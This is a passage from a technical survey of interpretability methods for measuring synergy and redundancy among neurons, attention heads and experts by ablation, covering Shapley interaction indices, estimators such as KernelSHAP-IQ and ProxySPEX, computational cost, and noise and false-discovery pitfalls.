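
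The equal split discards the information that matters most for synergy and redundancy. The table compares three two-neuron games. In each game, the output is 0 when both neurons are ablated and 1 when both are intact. The interaction is the pair's dividend.

| Game | Output with A only | Output with B only | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
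| Additive | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Ablating A alone would distinguish the three games, but the Shapley values are the same in all of them.

Redundancy also lowers each neuron's Shapley value, so a neuron with a low value may still belong to an important group. If any one of ten neurons is enough to produce an output of 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.1. All ten would then rank below an independent neuron that contributes 0.2, although removing them together would reduce the output five times as much.

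### Rankings of filters, neurons and experts

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applied Shapley values to the filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 of them. A filter applies the same weights at every position in an image, so it produces a grid of activations and is a larger unit than a single neuron. The study replaced each ablated filter's output with its average and used accuracy as the value function. It could not compute exact values, so it estimated them from sampled orderings of the filters.

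Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. When filters were chosen by neuron conductance, a score based on gradients, about twice as many had to be removed to lower accuracy by the same amount.

The team also ranked filters for single classes, such as "zebra" and "carousel". Removing the top-ranked filters for a class hurt its recognition more than removing the filters chosen by single ablation. One likely reason is that the Shapley value includes a filter's effect when other filters that could compensate for it are missing.

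Ghorbani and Zou changed the value function to find filters whose removal would repair a network. In a network that classifies faces by gender, they removed the filters that lowered accuracy most on a balanced set of faces. Accuracy on black women's faces rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. In Inception-v3, removing 16 filters reduced the success rate of one adversarial attack, which adds tiny changes to images to cause errors, from almost 100% to 0.1%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74% to 67%. They note that an attacker who knew about the change could still fool the modified network.

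These experiments are good evidence that the ranking finds important filters, but they reveal little about how the filters work together, because a set of 20 important filters could be additive, synergistic or partly redundant.

A more recent study, *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* by Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), used the same approach on units of several sizes. In its smallest experiment, the units were the 200 hidden neurons of a handwritten-digit classifier, ablated by setting them to zero. The team trained ten networks with each of two penalties on large weights, and ten with no penalty. Removing the 40 highest-ranked neurons reduced accuracy to chance in the networks with a penalty, but only to 50% in those without one.

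Removing the 160 lowest-ranked neurons had no effect on accuracy in the networks with a penalty. This rules out credit being split among redundant neurons as the reason for their low values, because removing a whole redundant group would have lowered accuracy. In the networks without a penalty, accuracy fell slightly.

The largest experiment covered Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight experts in each of its 32 layers. Each expert is an entire subnetwork, and the model uses two per layer for each token. Estimating values for the 256 experts from 1,000 random orders took almost nine days on one graphics processor. Dixit and colleagues then tested the arithmetic ranking on school mathematics problems, about 65% of which the full model answered correctly. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%, while removing the 40 highest-ranked reduced it to zero.

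The 14% loss could come from many small independent contributions or from redundant experts that shared credit. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions cannot show whether units overlap or depend on one another, and they plan to measure pairs in later work.

### Three interaction indices

An interaction index starts from the joint effect of a pair in a particular context *T*, which is a set of other intact neurons:

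$$\Delta_{ij}(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T).$$

This is the pair's dividend when *T* is empty, and the damage interaction *J* from the previous section with its sign reversed when all the other neurons are intact. The indices below average it over all contexts, and a positive value means the pair behaves more like AND than OR.

Interaction indices differ in how they treat the dividends of larger sets. A researcher who reports only single neurons and pairs (a maximum order of two) must decide how to handle the effects of triples and larger sets.

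**The Shapley interaction index** treats the set *T* as one merged player and gives it an equal share of each dividend it takes part in:

$$I_{\mathrm{SII}}(T)=\sum_{S\supseteq T}\frac{w(S)}{|S|-|T|+1}.$$

When a pair of neurons is merged into one player, a triple's dividend is split equally between the merged pair and the third neuron, so each of the triple's three pairs gets half of it. The index's scores do not depend on the maximum interaction order, and they need not add up to the group's output.

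**The Shapley-Taylor index** comes from *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* by Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020). Sets below the maximum order *k* keep their own dividends. Sets of size *k* also receive everything above that order, in equal shares:

$$I_{\mathrm{ST}}(T)=\begin{cases}w(T)&|T|<k\\[4pt]\displaystyle\sum_{S\supseteq T}w(S)\Big/\binom{|S|}{k}&|T|=k.\end{cases}$$

Each pair gets a third of a triple's dividend when *k* is 2, and the scores always add up to the group's output.

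**Faith-Shap**, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, introduced, looks for the scores that best reproduce the whole table. It predicts each coalition's output by adding the scores of all sets inside it, up to size *k*, and minimises the weighted squared error. The predictions for the empty and full coalitions must be exact. In terms of dividends, a set *T* of size *t* gets

$$I_{\mathrm{FS}}(T)=w(T)+(-1)^{k-t}\,\frac{t}{k+t}\binom{k}{t}\sum_{\substack{S\supset T\\|S|>k}}\frac{\binom{|S|-1}{k}}{\binom{|S|+k-1}{k+t}}\,w(S).$$

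When *k* is 2, each pair gets half of a triple's dividend and each single neuron gets minus one sixth of it. The total is 3 × 1/2 − 3 × 1/6 = 1, so the scores again add up to the whole dividend.

The table applies the indices to A, B and C. For single neurons, the Shapley interaction index equals the Shapley value.

| Set | Dividend | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | Faith-Shap, order 2 |
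|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 1.33 |
| B | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 1.33 |
| C | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| A, B | −1 | −2 | −1.67 | −2 |
| A, C | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| B, C | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| A, B, C | −2 | −2 | – | – |

By all three indices, A and B overlap and C depends on each of them. Faith-Shap's scores predict the output of every coalition of one or two neurons to within 1/3. Shapley-Taylor's scores are exact for single neurons but wrong by 2/3 for every pair.

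### Choosing the contexts that count

The choice of index also determines which contexts count most. For a pair in a group of 12 neurons, which leaves ten others, the weights are as follows.

| Other neurons intact | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | Faith-Shap, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 16.7% | 3.8% |
| Five | 9.1% | 9.1% | 12.6% |
| All ten | 9.1% | 1.5% | 3.8% |

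The Shapley interaction index weights every context size equally. Shapley-Taylor depends mostly on contexts with few intact neurons, and Faith-Shap depends mostly on contexts with about half of them intact. None of the three gives much weight to the nearly intact network, where the model normally operates. Researchers who want to know what happens when a pair fails in the working model should therefore report *J* as well.

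The weights explain an example by Tsai and colleagues in which the indices differ in sign. Eleven people are available for a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1 unit, but every pair on the team loses 0.1 units through friction. An accurate summary would give each pair about −0.1. Faith-Shap gives −0.091, the Shapley interaction index gives 0, and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1. The first two people to join produce nothing alone but 1.9 units together, so a pair has a large positive interaction when nobody else is on the team. Shapley-Taylor gives this empty context the most weight.

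Another example favours Shapley-Taylor. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider three inputs that each add 1 to the output, and a further *c* that appears only when all three are present. Shapley-Taylor gives each input 1 and each pair *c*/3. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair *c*/2, so the three pairs total 1.5*c*, although the joint effect is only *c*. Faith-Shap also gives each pair *c*/2, but lowers each input's score to 1 − *c*/6 to keep the total correct. If *c* is 9, an input that adds 1 by itself has a score of −0.5.

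Shapley-Taylor is easier to interpret when the effect of a neuron by itself matters. Faith-Shap is better for predicting the effects of many ablations from a short list of scores.

The indices agree exactly for pairs if every set of three or more neurons has a dividend of zero. Ren and colleagues found that high-order dividends were usually close to zero in three language models, but their players were parts of the input rather than neurons. Large groups of neurons that can replace one another may not follow this pattern. In the ten-copy example above, a set of *m* copies has a dividend of +1 if *m* is odd and −1 if *m* is even, so the dividends do not shrink as the sets get larger.

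Discarding higher orders without checking them is therefore risky. Bouchaffra ranked attention heads for pruning by a truncated Shapley value:

$$\phi_i\approx w(\{i\})+\tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}w(\{i,j\}).$$

For A, B and C, this formula gives 1.5, 1.5 and 2. These values sum to 5 instead of 3 because the formula omits the triple's dividend of −2. The omitted terms were also nonzero in Bouchaffra's study. Its value function was an entropy estimated from recordings, so the ranking does not measure the causal effect of removing a head.

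### Three-way XOR

The treatment of higher-order interactions matters most when all of the interaction involves three or more inputs. Aghilar and colleagues use the parity of three on-or-off inputs, where the correct output is 1 if an odd number of inputs are on. They remove an input by replacing it with a random bit. The expected output is 1/2 if any input is missing, and either 0 or 1 if all three are present.

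When the correct output is 1, the triple has a dividend of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and all other dividends except the constant baseline are zero. This dividend appears in the summaries as follows.

| Measure | Each input | Each pair | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/6 | – | – |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 1/6 | – |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
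| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1/12 | 1/4 | – |
| Faith-Shap, order 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

No pair interacts when the third input is missing, so the pair scores of 1/4 and 1/6 are shares of a three-way effect. If the correct output is 0, every sign in the table reverses because the value function is the network's output, even though the inputs cooperate in the same way. Using accuracy or negative loss as the value function would avoid this.

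### The case against a single signed score

Aghilar and colleagues object that signed pair scores mix unique, redundant and synergistic effects. They base this objection on a theorem about three-way XOR. The theorem states that one family of indices, including Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, gives every pair zero and so misses the synergy. A second family, including the Shapley interaction index, gives every pair +1/4 or −1/4, which misrepresents a three-way effect as a pairwise one.

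The statement about Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap is true only if the maximum order is three or more. At order two, their pair scores are 1/6 and 1/4 respectively, as in the table. The pair scores cannot all be zero, because the scores must sum to 1/2. At order three, the pair scores are zero but the triple's score is 1/2, so the index still captures the effect. The example shows only that a report limited to pairs is inadequate for a three-way effect, not that signed numbers are inadequate.

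A majority vote among three neurons better supports the argument that Dhamdhere and colleagues make against the Shapley interaction index. The output is 1 if at least two neurons are intact. When the third neuron is ablated, the other two form an AND pair with an interaction of +1. When it is intact, they form an OR pair with an interaction of −1. The Shapley interaction index averages these to zero, the same score as for two neurons that never interact. Dhamdhere and colleagues use this case against the index, and Faith-Shap at order two also gives every pair zero. Shapley-Taylor gives 1/3 only because it weights the AND context twice as heavily as the OR context.

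Aghilar and colleagues propose to keep the extremes instead of the average. For each neuron, they compute the reduction in loss from restoring it in every context, and derive three numbers:

- Unique effect *U* is the smallest reduction in any context.
- Redundancy *R* is the reduction in the empty context minus the smallest reduction.
- Synergy *S* is the largest reduction in any context minus the reduction in the empty context.

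For pairs, synergy is the largest positive value of Δ*ᵢⱼ*(*T*) across all contexts, and redundancy is the absolute value of the most negative one. Each is zero if the interaction never has that sign. The table applies the single-neuron measures to the earlier examples, using the output in place of the reduction in loss.

| Game | Neuron | *U* | *R* | *S* | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
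| AND | Either | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| OR | Either | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Additive | Either | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Signal and amplifier | A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5/6 |
| Signal and amplifier | C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4/3 |
| Majority of three | Any | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The measures distinguish AND from OR, and they correctly describe A as replaceable by B and amplified by C. But they miss the redundancy in a majority vote of three neurons. When all three are intact, any one of them is dispensable, yet their redundancy is zero because the measure is based on what a neuron does alone, and a single neuron does nothing in this game. The pair scores describe this game better, with a synergy of 1 and a redundancy of 1.

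A minimum or maximum also depends on a single context. In a group of ten neurons, each neuron has 512 contexts, and the extreme value may come from one in which almost all the other neurons are ablated. An average is less sensitive to one unusual context or noisy measurement. Once the full table exists, finding the extremes requires no extra runs, so a researcher can report them next to the average and name the contexts in which they occur.

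### A ratio of 411

To support their argument, Aghilar and colleagues trained small networks on three-way XOR with a fourth, irrelevant input. They added the unique effect, the pair's synergy and the pair's redundancy, then divided the sum by the size of the pair's signed score. The result was as high as 411, and they present this ratio as the factor by which their measures recover more of the interaction than signed scores do.

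This is hard to reconcile with their theorem. In an ideal network, the pair's synergy is 1/2 and the other two terms are zero. The Shapley interaction index has a size of 1/4, so the ratio should be 2. They report 411.14. If the numerator is 1/2, the index would have to be about 0.001 in size.

This is most likely because opposite signs cancelled. Of the 16 possible inputs, eight have a pair score of +1/4 and eight have −1/4, so the average is zero. Training errors would leave a small remainder. The paper does not specify whether the scores were averaged before or after taking absolute values, but the ratio for Faith-Shap, 411.88, is almost the same. Cancellation would explain this because it makes both scores small, whereas under the theorem the two ratios should have been very different.

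The new measures use loss, which does not change sign with the label. Applying the Shapley interaction index to negative loss gives +1/4 on every input, so the ratio would be 2 even after averaging. The figure of 411 therefore probably results from the choice of value function and the order of averaging.

A second test used eight inputs with known roles, including a redundant pair, a synergistic pair and a synergistic triple. The correlation with the true roles was 0.98 for unique effects and 0.91 for the synergy of pairs. For redundancy, it was only 0.26 for pairs and 0.19 for single inputs. In this test, the method detected synergy well but did not reliably detect redundancy.

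### Ten attention heads in GPT-2

Aghilar and colleagues also applied their measures to ten attention heads in GPT-2 small on the two-names task. They evaluated all 1,024 subsets with mean ablation on 30 prompts, and repeated this with five samples of prompts. The value function was the logit difference between the two names. The table lists five heads. S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and the induction head helps detect the repetition.

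| Head | Role | *U* | *R* | *S* | Effect when restored alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 | −0.052 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 | 0.153 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 | −0.235 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 | 0.467 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 | 0.369 |

L10H0 lowers the logit difference when the other nine heads are ablated, but raises it by 0.78 in its best context. Aghilar and colleagues say single-head patching cannot detect such heads. This holds when patching restores one head to a damaged network, but ablating one head in the intact network might find some of them without the full table of subset effects.

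Most of L9H6's redundancy of 1.368 reflects interference rather than backups. A perfect backup would reduce the head's contribution from 0.153 to zero, which accounts for only 0.153 of the redundancy. The other 1.214 is the amount by which the head lowers the logit difference in its worst context. Whenever *U* is negative, *R* combines overlap with interference, which is the kind of mixing the method was meant to remove.

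The next table gives the average pair scores by role for the ten heads and for a follow-up with all 26 heads in the known circuit. Duplicate-token heads also detect the repeated name.

| Pairs of heads | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
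| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

In the ten-head results, synergy is higher than redundancy for both name movers and S-inhibition heads. This contradicts Aghilar and colleagues' prediction that heads with the same role would be mainly redundant, though they describe the results as confirming it. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the S-inhibition pairs mildly synergistic. With 26 heads, redundancy is slightly higher than synergy.

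The 26-head search also appears to have missed some contexts. Both experiments include the same four S-inhibition heads, and so the same six pairs. Every context from the ten-head experiment is also possible with 26 heads, so a pair's maximum synergy cannot fall if the prompts and ablations are the same and the search is complete. However, the average maximum fell from 0.200 to 0.148. The 26 heads have 67 million subsets, which suggests that the team sampled them instead of testing them all, although different prompts could also explain the drop.

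The strongest synergy in the ten-head experiment, between the induction head and the S-inhibition heads, may be serial dependence. The induction head, L5H5, is in layer 5, and the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 use information about the repeated name from earlier heads. Such a chain has a positive interaction, just like an AND pattern. Aghilar and colleagues describe these heads as cooperating to suppress competing words. Their measurements cannot distinguish that from one head passing information to another, but path patching could.

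A similar problem affects the strongest redundancy they mention in the 26-head circuit. Redundancy exceeds synergy by an average of 0.877 in pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with a head that lowers the correct name's logit. L8H6 and L10H7 are one such pair. As the previous section explained, they interact because L8H6 makes L10H7 more harmful, not because either can replace the other.

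## Keeping the cost down when there are too many subsets

These measurements take a lot of computation because the number of coalitions within a group doubles with every neuron added, and a network contains an enormous number of possible groups. Sampling reduces the computation needed to measure one large group, but searching a whole layer also requires a fast way to discard most of the candidate groups.

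The table shows both problems for Llama-3.1-8B. The times assume 1.7 seconds per run, the time Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed in *ProxySPEX* to test one ablated version of the model on 120 multiple-choice questions with one H100 GPU.

| What the researcher measures | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All coalitions of 12 neurons | 4,096 | 1.9 hours |
| All coalitions of 20 neurons | 1,048,576 | 21 days |
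| All pairs in one layer of 14,336 neurons | 103 million | 5.5 years |
| All triples in that layer | 491 billion | 26,000 years |

The last two rows count only one joint ablation per pair or triple, with every other neuron intact. Smaller models run faster, but each added component doubles the number of subsets, which soon cancels the gain. Aghilar and colleagues' ten-head GPT-2 experiment took about 21 minutes on one ordinary processor. At that speed, testing all subsets of the 26-head circuit would take 2.6 years.

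### Random orders

A neuron's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over every order in which the neurons could be restored, so the simplest estimate averages over a random sample of orders. For a group of 100 neurons, one order takes 101 runs and gives one marginal contribution per neuron. The estimate is unbiased whatever the network computes, but its error shrinks slowly. If a neuron's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the standard error is 0.05 logits with 100 orders and 0.025 with 400.

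Random orders work much less well for interactions. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) points out that each run updates only a small fraction of the scores, because an order gives information about a pair only if its two neurons are adjacent. In a group of 100 neurons, each order has 99 adjacent pairs out of 4,950 possible pairs. Each adjacent pair also needs an extra run with the second neuron restored before the first. Collecting 100 measurements of every pair would take about a million runs.

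### Stopping early

Ghorbani and Zou made random orders practical for 17,216 image filters partly by stopping early. Their algorithm starts from the intact network and removes filters one by one. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, it gives all the remaining filters in that order a contribution of zero. This reduced the computation almost tenfold.

The other shortcut comes from multi-armed bandits, methods for dividing trials among options with unknown rewards. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter's Shapley value and samples a filter only while its interval contains the 100th-highest estimate, so it stops sampling filters that are clearly inside or outside the top 100. On a face classifier with 2,976 filters, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples instead of about 100,000. The resulting values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from ordinary sampling.

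These shortcuts suit a whole image classifier better than a small group of neurons. Accuracy stays near chance once a network is broken, but a logit difference can keep rising or falling. If the rest of the network stays intact, ablating all 12 members of a group may never break it, in which case the first shortcut saves nothing. The bandit rule also drops filters with low values early, including redundant filters that share credit with one another.

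### Regression

A single run contains information about every neuron in the group, and regression uses all of it. KernelSHAP, the standard version for Shapley values, looks for the scores φ that minimise

$$\sum_{0<|T|<n}\binom{n-2}{|T|-1}^{-1}\Bigl[v(T)-\sum_{i\in T}\phi_i\Bigr]^2,$$

on the condition that the scores add up to the full group's output. (The output with the whole group ablated counts as zero.) If the sum includes every coalition, the solution is exactly the Shapley value. With a sample of coalitions, it is an estimate.

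KernelSHAP-IQ extends this to interactions by fitting the Shapley values first and then fitting pair scores to what they leave unexplained. In the second round, a pair's score is multiplied by −1/2 in the prediction whenever exactly one of its neurons is intact. In the earlier example of a signal and an amplifier, the amplifier C has a Shapley value of 1.33, so the first round predicts an output of 1.33 when only C is intact, but the true output is zero. C's two pair scores are 1 each, so the second round subtracts 1/2 for each pair and lowers the prediction to 0.33.

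Fumagalli and colleagues proved that the pair scores converge to the Shapley interaction index. For triples and larger sets, the method relies on a conjecture that they checked only numerically, and errors from one round carry over into the next. The method was more accurate than three sampling methods on two tabular datasets. On a language model with 14 words as the players, the best sampling method matched it for pairs but not for triples.

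The main limit is the number of scores to estimate. A group of 100 neurons has 5,050 scores for single neurons and pairs, and a group of 1,000 has 500,500. Ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as scores. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) reports results with the number of runs fixed at 10,000. Adding about 1,000 interaction terms to the regression reduced the error in the Shapley values at least sixfold, but adding too many made the model overfit the sample and reversed the gains.

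*shapiq* (2024) describes an open-source library with seven methods for estimating interactions, seven for Shapley values, and exact calculation for small groups. It also includes exact answers for 2,042 benchmark games for testing new estimators. The methods need only a function that returns the output for a given coalition, so they also work for neurons. Their accuracy on neurons is less certain, because most published tests use words, image regions or table columns as the players.

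### Looking for a few large interactions

If only a few interactions matter, a researcher can find them without fitting a score for every pair. *SPEX* (2025) and its successor ProxySPEX do this with Fourier coefficients:

$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S).$$

For a pair of neurons, *F* is a quarter of the pair's average interaction, with all contexts weighted equally. *SPEX* uses these coefficients instead of dividends because small random errors in the outputs stay small in the coefficients, while dividends can amplify them. Converting the results into dividends removes this benefit, since the conversion multiplies the coefficients and their errors by 2ᵏ for a set of *k* neurons.

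ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. Draw random coalitions in which each neuron has an even chance of being intact, and record the outputs. Butler and colleagues used between 2*n* log₂ *n* and 8*n* log₂ *n* runs. The upper figure is about 5,300 for 100 neurons.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from the list of intact neurons. These are small decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.
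3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in two of their tests.

This took about a tenth of the runs that SPEX needed for the same accuracy. The saving depends on interactions being hierarchical, meaning that when several units interact, smaller sets of the same units do too. The assumption held well for words and image patches. When Butler and colleagues removed one member from a set with a large coefficient, the smaller set also had a large coefficient over 80% of the time.

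Methods that depend on hierarchy are weakest on a pure XOR, the cleanest form of synergy, because it breaks that assumption. A tree chooses one split at a time, and in an XOR pattern no single split improves the prediction, so nothing guides the tree to the right first split. In a simulation with ten five-way interactions and no lower-order effects, the boosted trees did poorly.

Random coalitions also cover some contexts badly. If each of 100 neurons has an even chance of being left intact, a sample will practically never include a coalition with 90 or more intact, so the results describe a heavily damaged network. Large AND patterns are also rare, since ten given neurons are all intact in only one coalition out of 1,024 on average, or about five times in 5,000 runs. A model can miss such an interaction and still predict almost all held-out coalitions correctly.

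Butler and colleagues also applied the method to the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They zeroed random subsets of the heads and measured accuracy on 120 history questions. The 5,000 runs took about 2.5 hours. They then used the fitted model to choose which heads to keep, and repeated the experiment for early, middle and late layers. On the remaining 111 questions, the pruned models were more accurate than models pruned using the LASSO, a regression that scores each head separately, or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets.

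Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, made up a larger share of the fitted effects in later layers. This experiment is the most direct evidence that sparse recovery works on model components, but it tested heads rather than neurons. With 111 test questions, a gap of a few percentage points between methods could be due to chance.

### Correcting the trees

Interactions calculated from trees describe the trees, which may not match the network. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ProxySHAP, which fits trees to the sampled coalitions, calculates the trees' interaction indices exactly, and estimates the interactions in the trees' errors. Adding the two gives the right answer once the sample includes every coalition.

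The correction has a cost in random error. For interactions of order *k* ≥ 2, the upper bound on its variance grows as

$$\frac{n^{\,k-1}}{m},$$

where *m* is the number of runs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 players, or when *m* is much larger than *n*ᵏ⁻¹. For triples among 100 neurons, this means far more than 10,000 runs. Without the correction, the method still worked with more than 1,000 players.

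Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX at small budgets and lower errors than KernelSHAP-IQ at large ones, often by several orders of magnitude. Some of the explained models were made of trees, which could favour a tree-based method, but ProxySHAP's advantage remained for transformers and other networks. The uncorrected version gives a pair a score of exactly zero whenever its neurons never occur on the same path through a tree, so a zero needs careful interpretation.

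### Screening a whole layer

A search through 103 million pairs needs a score that costs much less than one run per pair. The researcher can then run exact ablations on the best candidates. One option extends activation times gradient to second derivatives:

$$\Delta_{AB}\approx h_A\,h_B\,\frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial h_A\,\partial h_B},$$

where *h* is a neuron's activation and Δ is the interaction from zeroing the two neurons in the intact network. One calculation, at the cost of a few passes through the network, gives the second derivatives of one neuron with all the others. A layer therefore needs 14,336 such calculations.

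*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) uses a derivative to estimate how ablating an attention head changes the effect of the neuron layer after it. Derivatives describe small changes, but ablation often makes a large one. The bound on the estimate's error grows with the square of the change in the head's output, so a change ten times as large makes the bound a hundred times as large.

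This kind of screen can miss backups entirely. The OR gate from earlier, 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*), outputs 1 when *x* and *y* are both 1. At that point, small changes to the inputs have no effect, so all the first and second derivatives are zero. But zeroing both inputs lowers the output to 0.

In *CoCurve*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) avoid derivatives by comparing the effects of real ablations. They divided an 8-billion-parameter model into 768 units, each an attention head or a group of neurons, and recorded how ablating each unit changed the logits. For every pair of units, they calculated how closely the two changes aligned, giving more weight to likely tokens. The 768 runs produced scores for all 294,528 pairs.

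They used the scores to choose which units to prune, and kept the candidate that did the least damage on separate text. Their models predicted text better than those from competing pruning methods in 53 of 60 comparisons.

These scores are useful for pruning but do not measure interaction as defined here. Alignment predicts the joint damage, measured in KL divergence, by assuming that the logit changes from ablating each unit add up. Two independent units that raise the same token's logit therefore get a high score, while two units that back each other up perfectly get zero because ablating either one alone has no effect. A screen for synergy or redundancy needs exact joint ablations afterwards.

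Screening by single effects has a similar problem with XOR. Suppose the logit difference for "odd" is +1 when exactly one of two neurons is on and −1 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. Zeroing the first neuron lowers the output by 2 on a quarter of inputs and raises it by 2 on another quarter, so the average effect is zero. The same is true of the second neuron, but zeroing both lowers the output by 1 on average. A ranking by average signed effects would discard both neurons, while a ranking by average absolute effects would keep them. Absolute values don't help if the researcher instead starts with random values in both neurons and restores one, because the expected effect is then zero on every input.

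### Fewer orders or larger units

For a medium-sized group, the simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to ablate only single neurons and pairs. With 12 neurons, this takes 79 runs, including one with the intact network, instead of 4,096. However, it can miss effects that appear only when many neurons are removed. In the earlier example where any one of ten neurons is enough, ablation has no effect until all ten are removed.

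Starting from the fully ablated group reveals the pattern immediately, because every pair then has a dividend of −1. Running both sets of tests takes 158 runs for 12 neurons and about 10,100 for 100. The tests still miss effects that appear only when an intermediate number of neurons is ablated, such as a vote that needs six of 12 neurons.

Grouping neurons and treating each group as one player also reduces the number of runs. Twelve groups need 4,096 runs however many neurons they contain. The results can hide effects inside a group, such as two neurons that cancel each other out. Splitting an important group in half and testing each half shows where its effect comes from. If removing both halves does damage but removing either half alone does not, each half contains backups for the other. Communities of neurons that matter on the same prompts are a more sensible starting point than arbitrary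 blocks because their members are more likely to interact.

### Using the same random draw for all four coalitions

Resampling adds noise to each run because the output depends on which prompt supplies the replacement activations. A pair's interaction is computed from four runs (both neurons intact, only the first, only the second, and neither). Using the same replacement prompt in all four cancels much of the noise, which would add up if the prompts differed.

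Suppose random replacement gives each of the four outputs a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. With separate draws, the interaction has a standard deviation of 1 logit. If a shared draw gives the outputs a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the interaction's standard deviation falls to 0.32 logits, and the researcher needs only a tenth as many runs for the same precision.

Aghilar and colleagues call this diamond sampling and give the exact condition for it to help. Let *V* be the sum of the four outputs' variances and *K* the number of times the researcher repeats the measurement. Then

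$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Var}_{\text{separate}}&=\frac{V}{K}\\
\mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}}&=\frac{V-2(\Sigma_{\text{adj}}-\Sigma_{\text{diag}})}{K}.
\end{aligned}$$

Σ_adj is the sum of the four covariances between coalitions that differ by one neuron. Σ_diag is the sum of the other two covariances: one between the coalition with both neurons and the coalition with neither, and one between the coalition with only the first neuron and the coalition with only the second. Sharing reduces the variance when Σ_adj is larger than Σ_diag. This is usually the case when removing one neuron changes the output less than removing both or swapping one for the other.

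In the ten-head GPT-2 experiment, the condition held for all 45 pairs. Separate sampling had 108 to 9,807 times the variance of diamond sampling, with a median ratio of 886. On three-way XOR, the condition failed and the ratio was about 0.86, so diamond sampling was slightly worse.

The median of 886 overstates what most researchers would gain. The GPT-2 experiment used mean ablation, which has no random replacement and therefore no such noise to cancel. The separate method in this comparison also chose a different random context for each of the four coalitions, so the ratio reflects the variation between those contexts. Few people would measure a pair's interaction this way, because its definition already uses one context for all four. Sharing the replacement prompts is still good practice because it takes no extra work, but these ratios do not measure how much it helps by itself.

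### Noise in the most extreme context

Random error is a particular problem for measures that report the largest or smallest effect across all contexts, such as those of Aghilar and colleagues. In a group of ten neurons, a pair has 256 contexts. Suppose the pair never interacts, but each measured interaction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 logits. On average, the largest of the 256 values will be about 0.28 and the smallest about −0.28, so the pair will seem to have both synergy and redundancy.

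Testing only some of the contexts causes the opposite error. The sample may not include the true extreme, so synergy and redundancy look too small and a neuron's unique effect looks too large. Aghilar and colleagues therefore warn that a positive unique effect from a partial search may not be real. When the outputs are noisy and the search is partial, both errors occur, and the researcher cannot tell which is larger.

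They also calculate how many random draws would guarantee a given precision. To have every coalition's average loss within ε of its true value with probability 1 − α, each coalition needs

$$K\ge\frac{B^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2M}{\alpha}$$

draws, where *B* is the range of possible losses and *M* the number of coalitions. For 1,024 coalitions, a range of 1, an ε of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this comes to 2,125 draws each, or about 2.2 million runs. Even then, the guarantee for a single neuron's synergy and redundancy is only ±4ε, or ±0.2. The formula assumes the worst case, so real errors are usually smaller. A cheaper precaution is to find the most extreme context with half of the prompts and measure the interaction there with the other half.

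### False finds among millions of pairs

A large search also finds pairs that only look as if they interact. Suppose 1,000 of the 103 million pairs in a layer interact, and a test at *p* < 0.001 detects 80% of them. The test finds 800 real pairs and about 102,750 false ones, so more than 99% of the pairs it finds don't interact.

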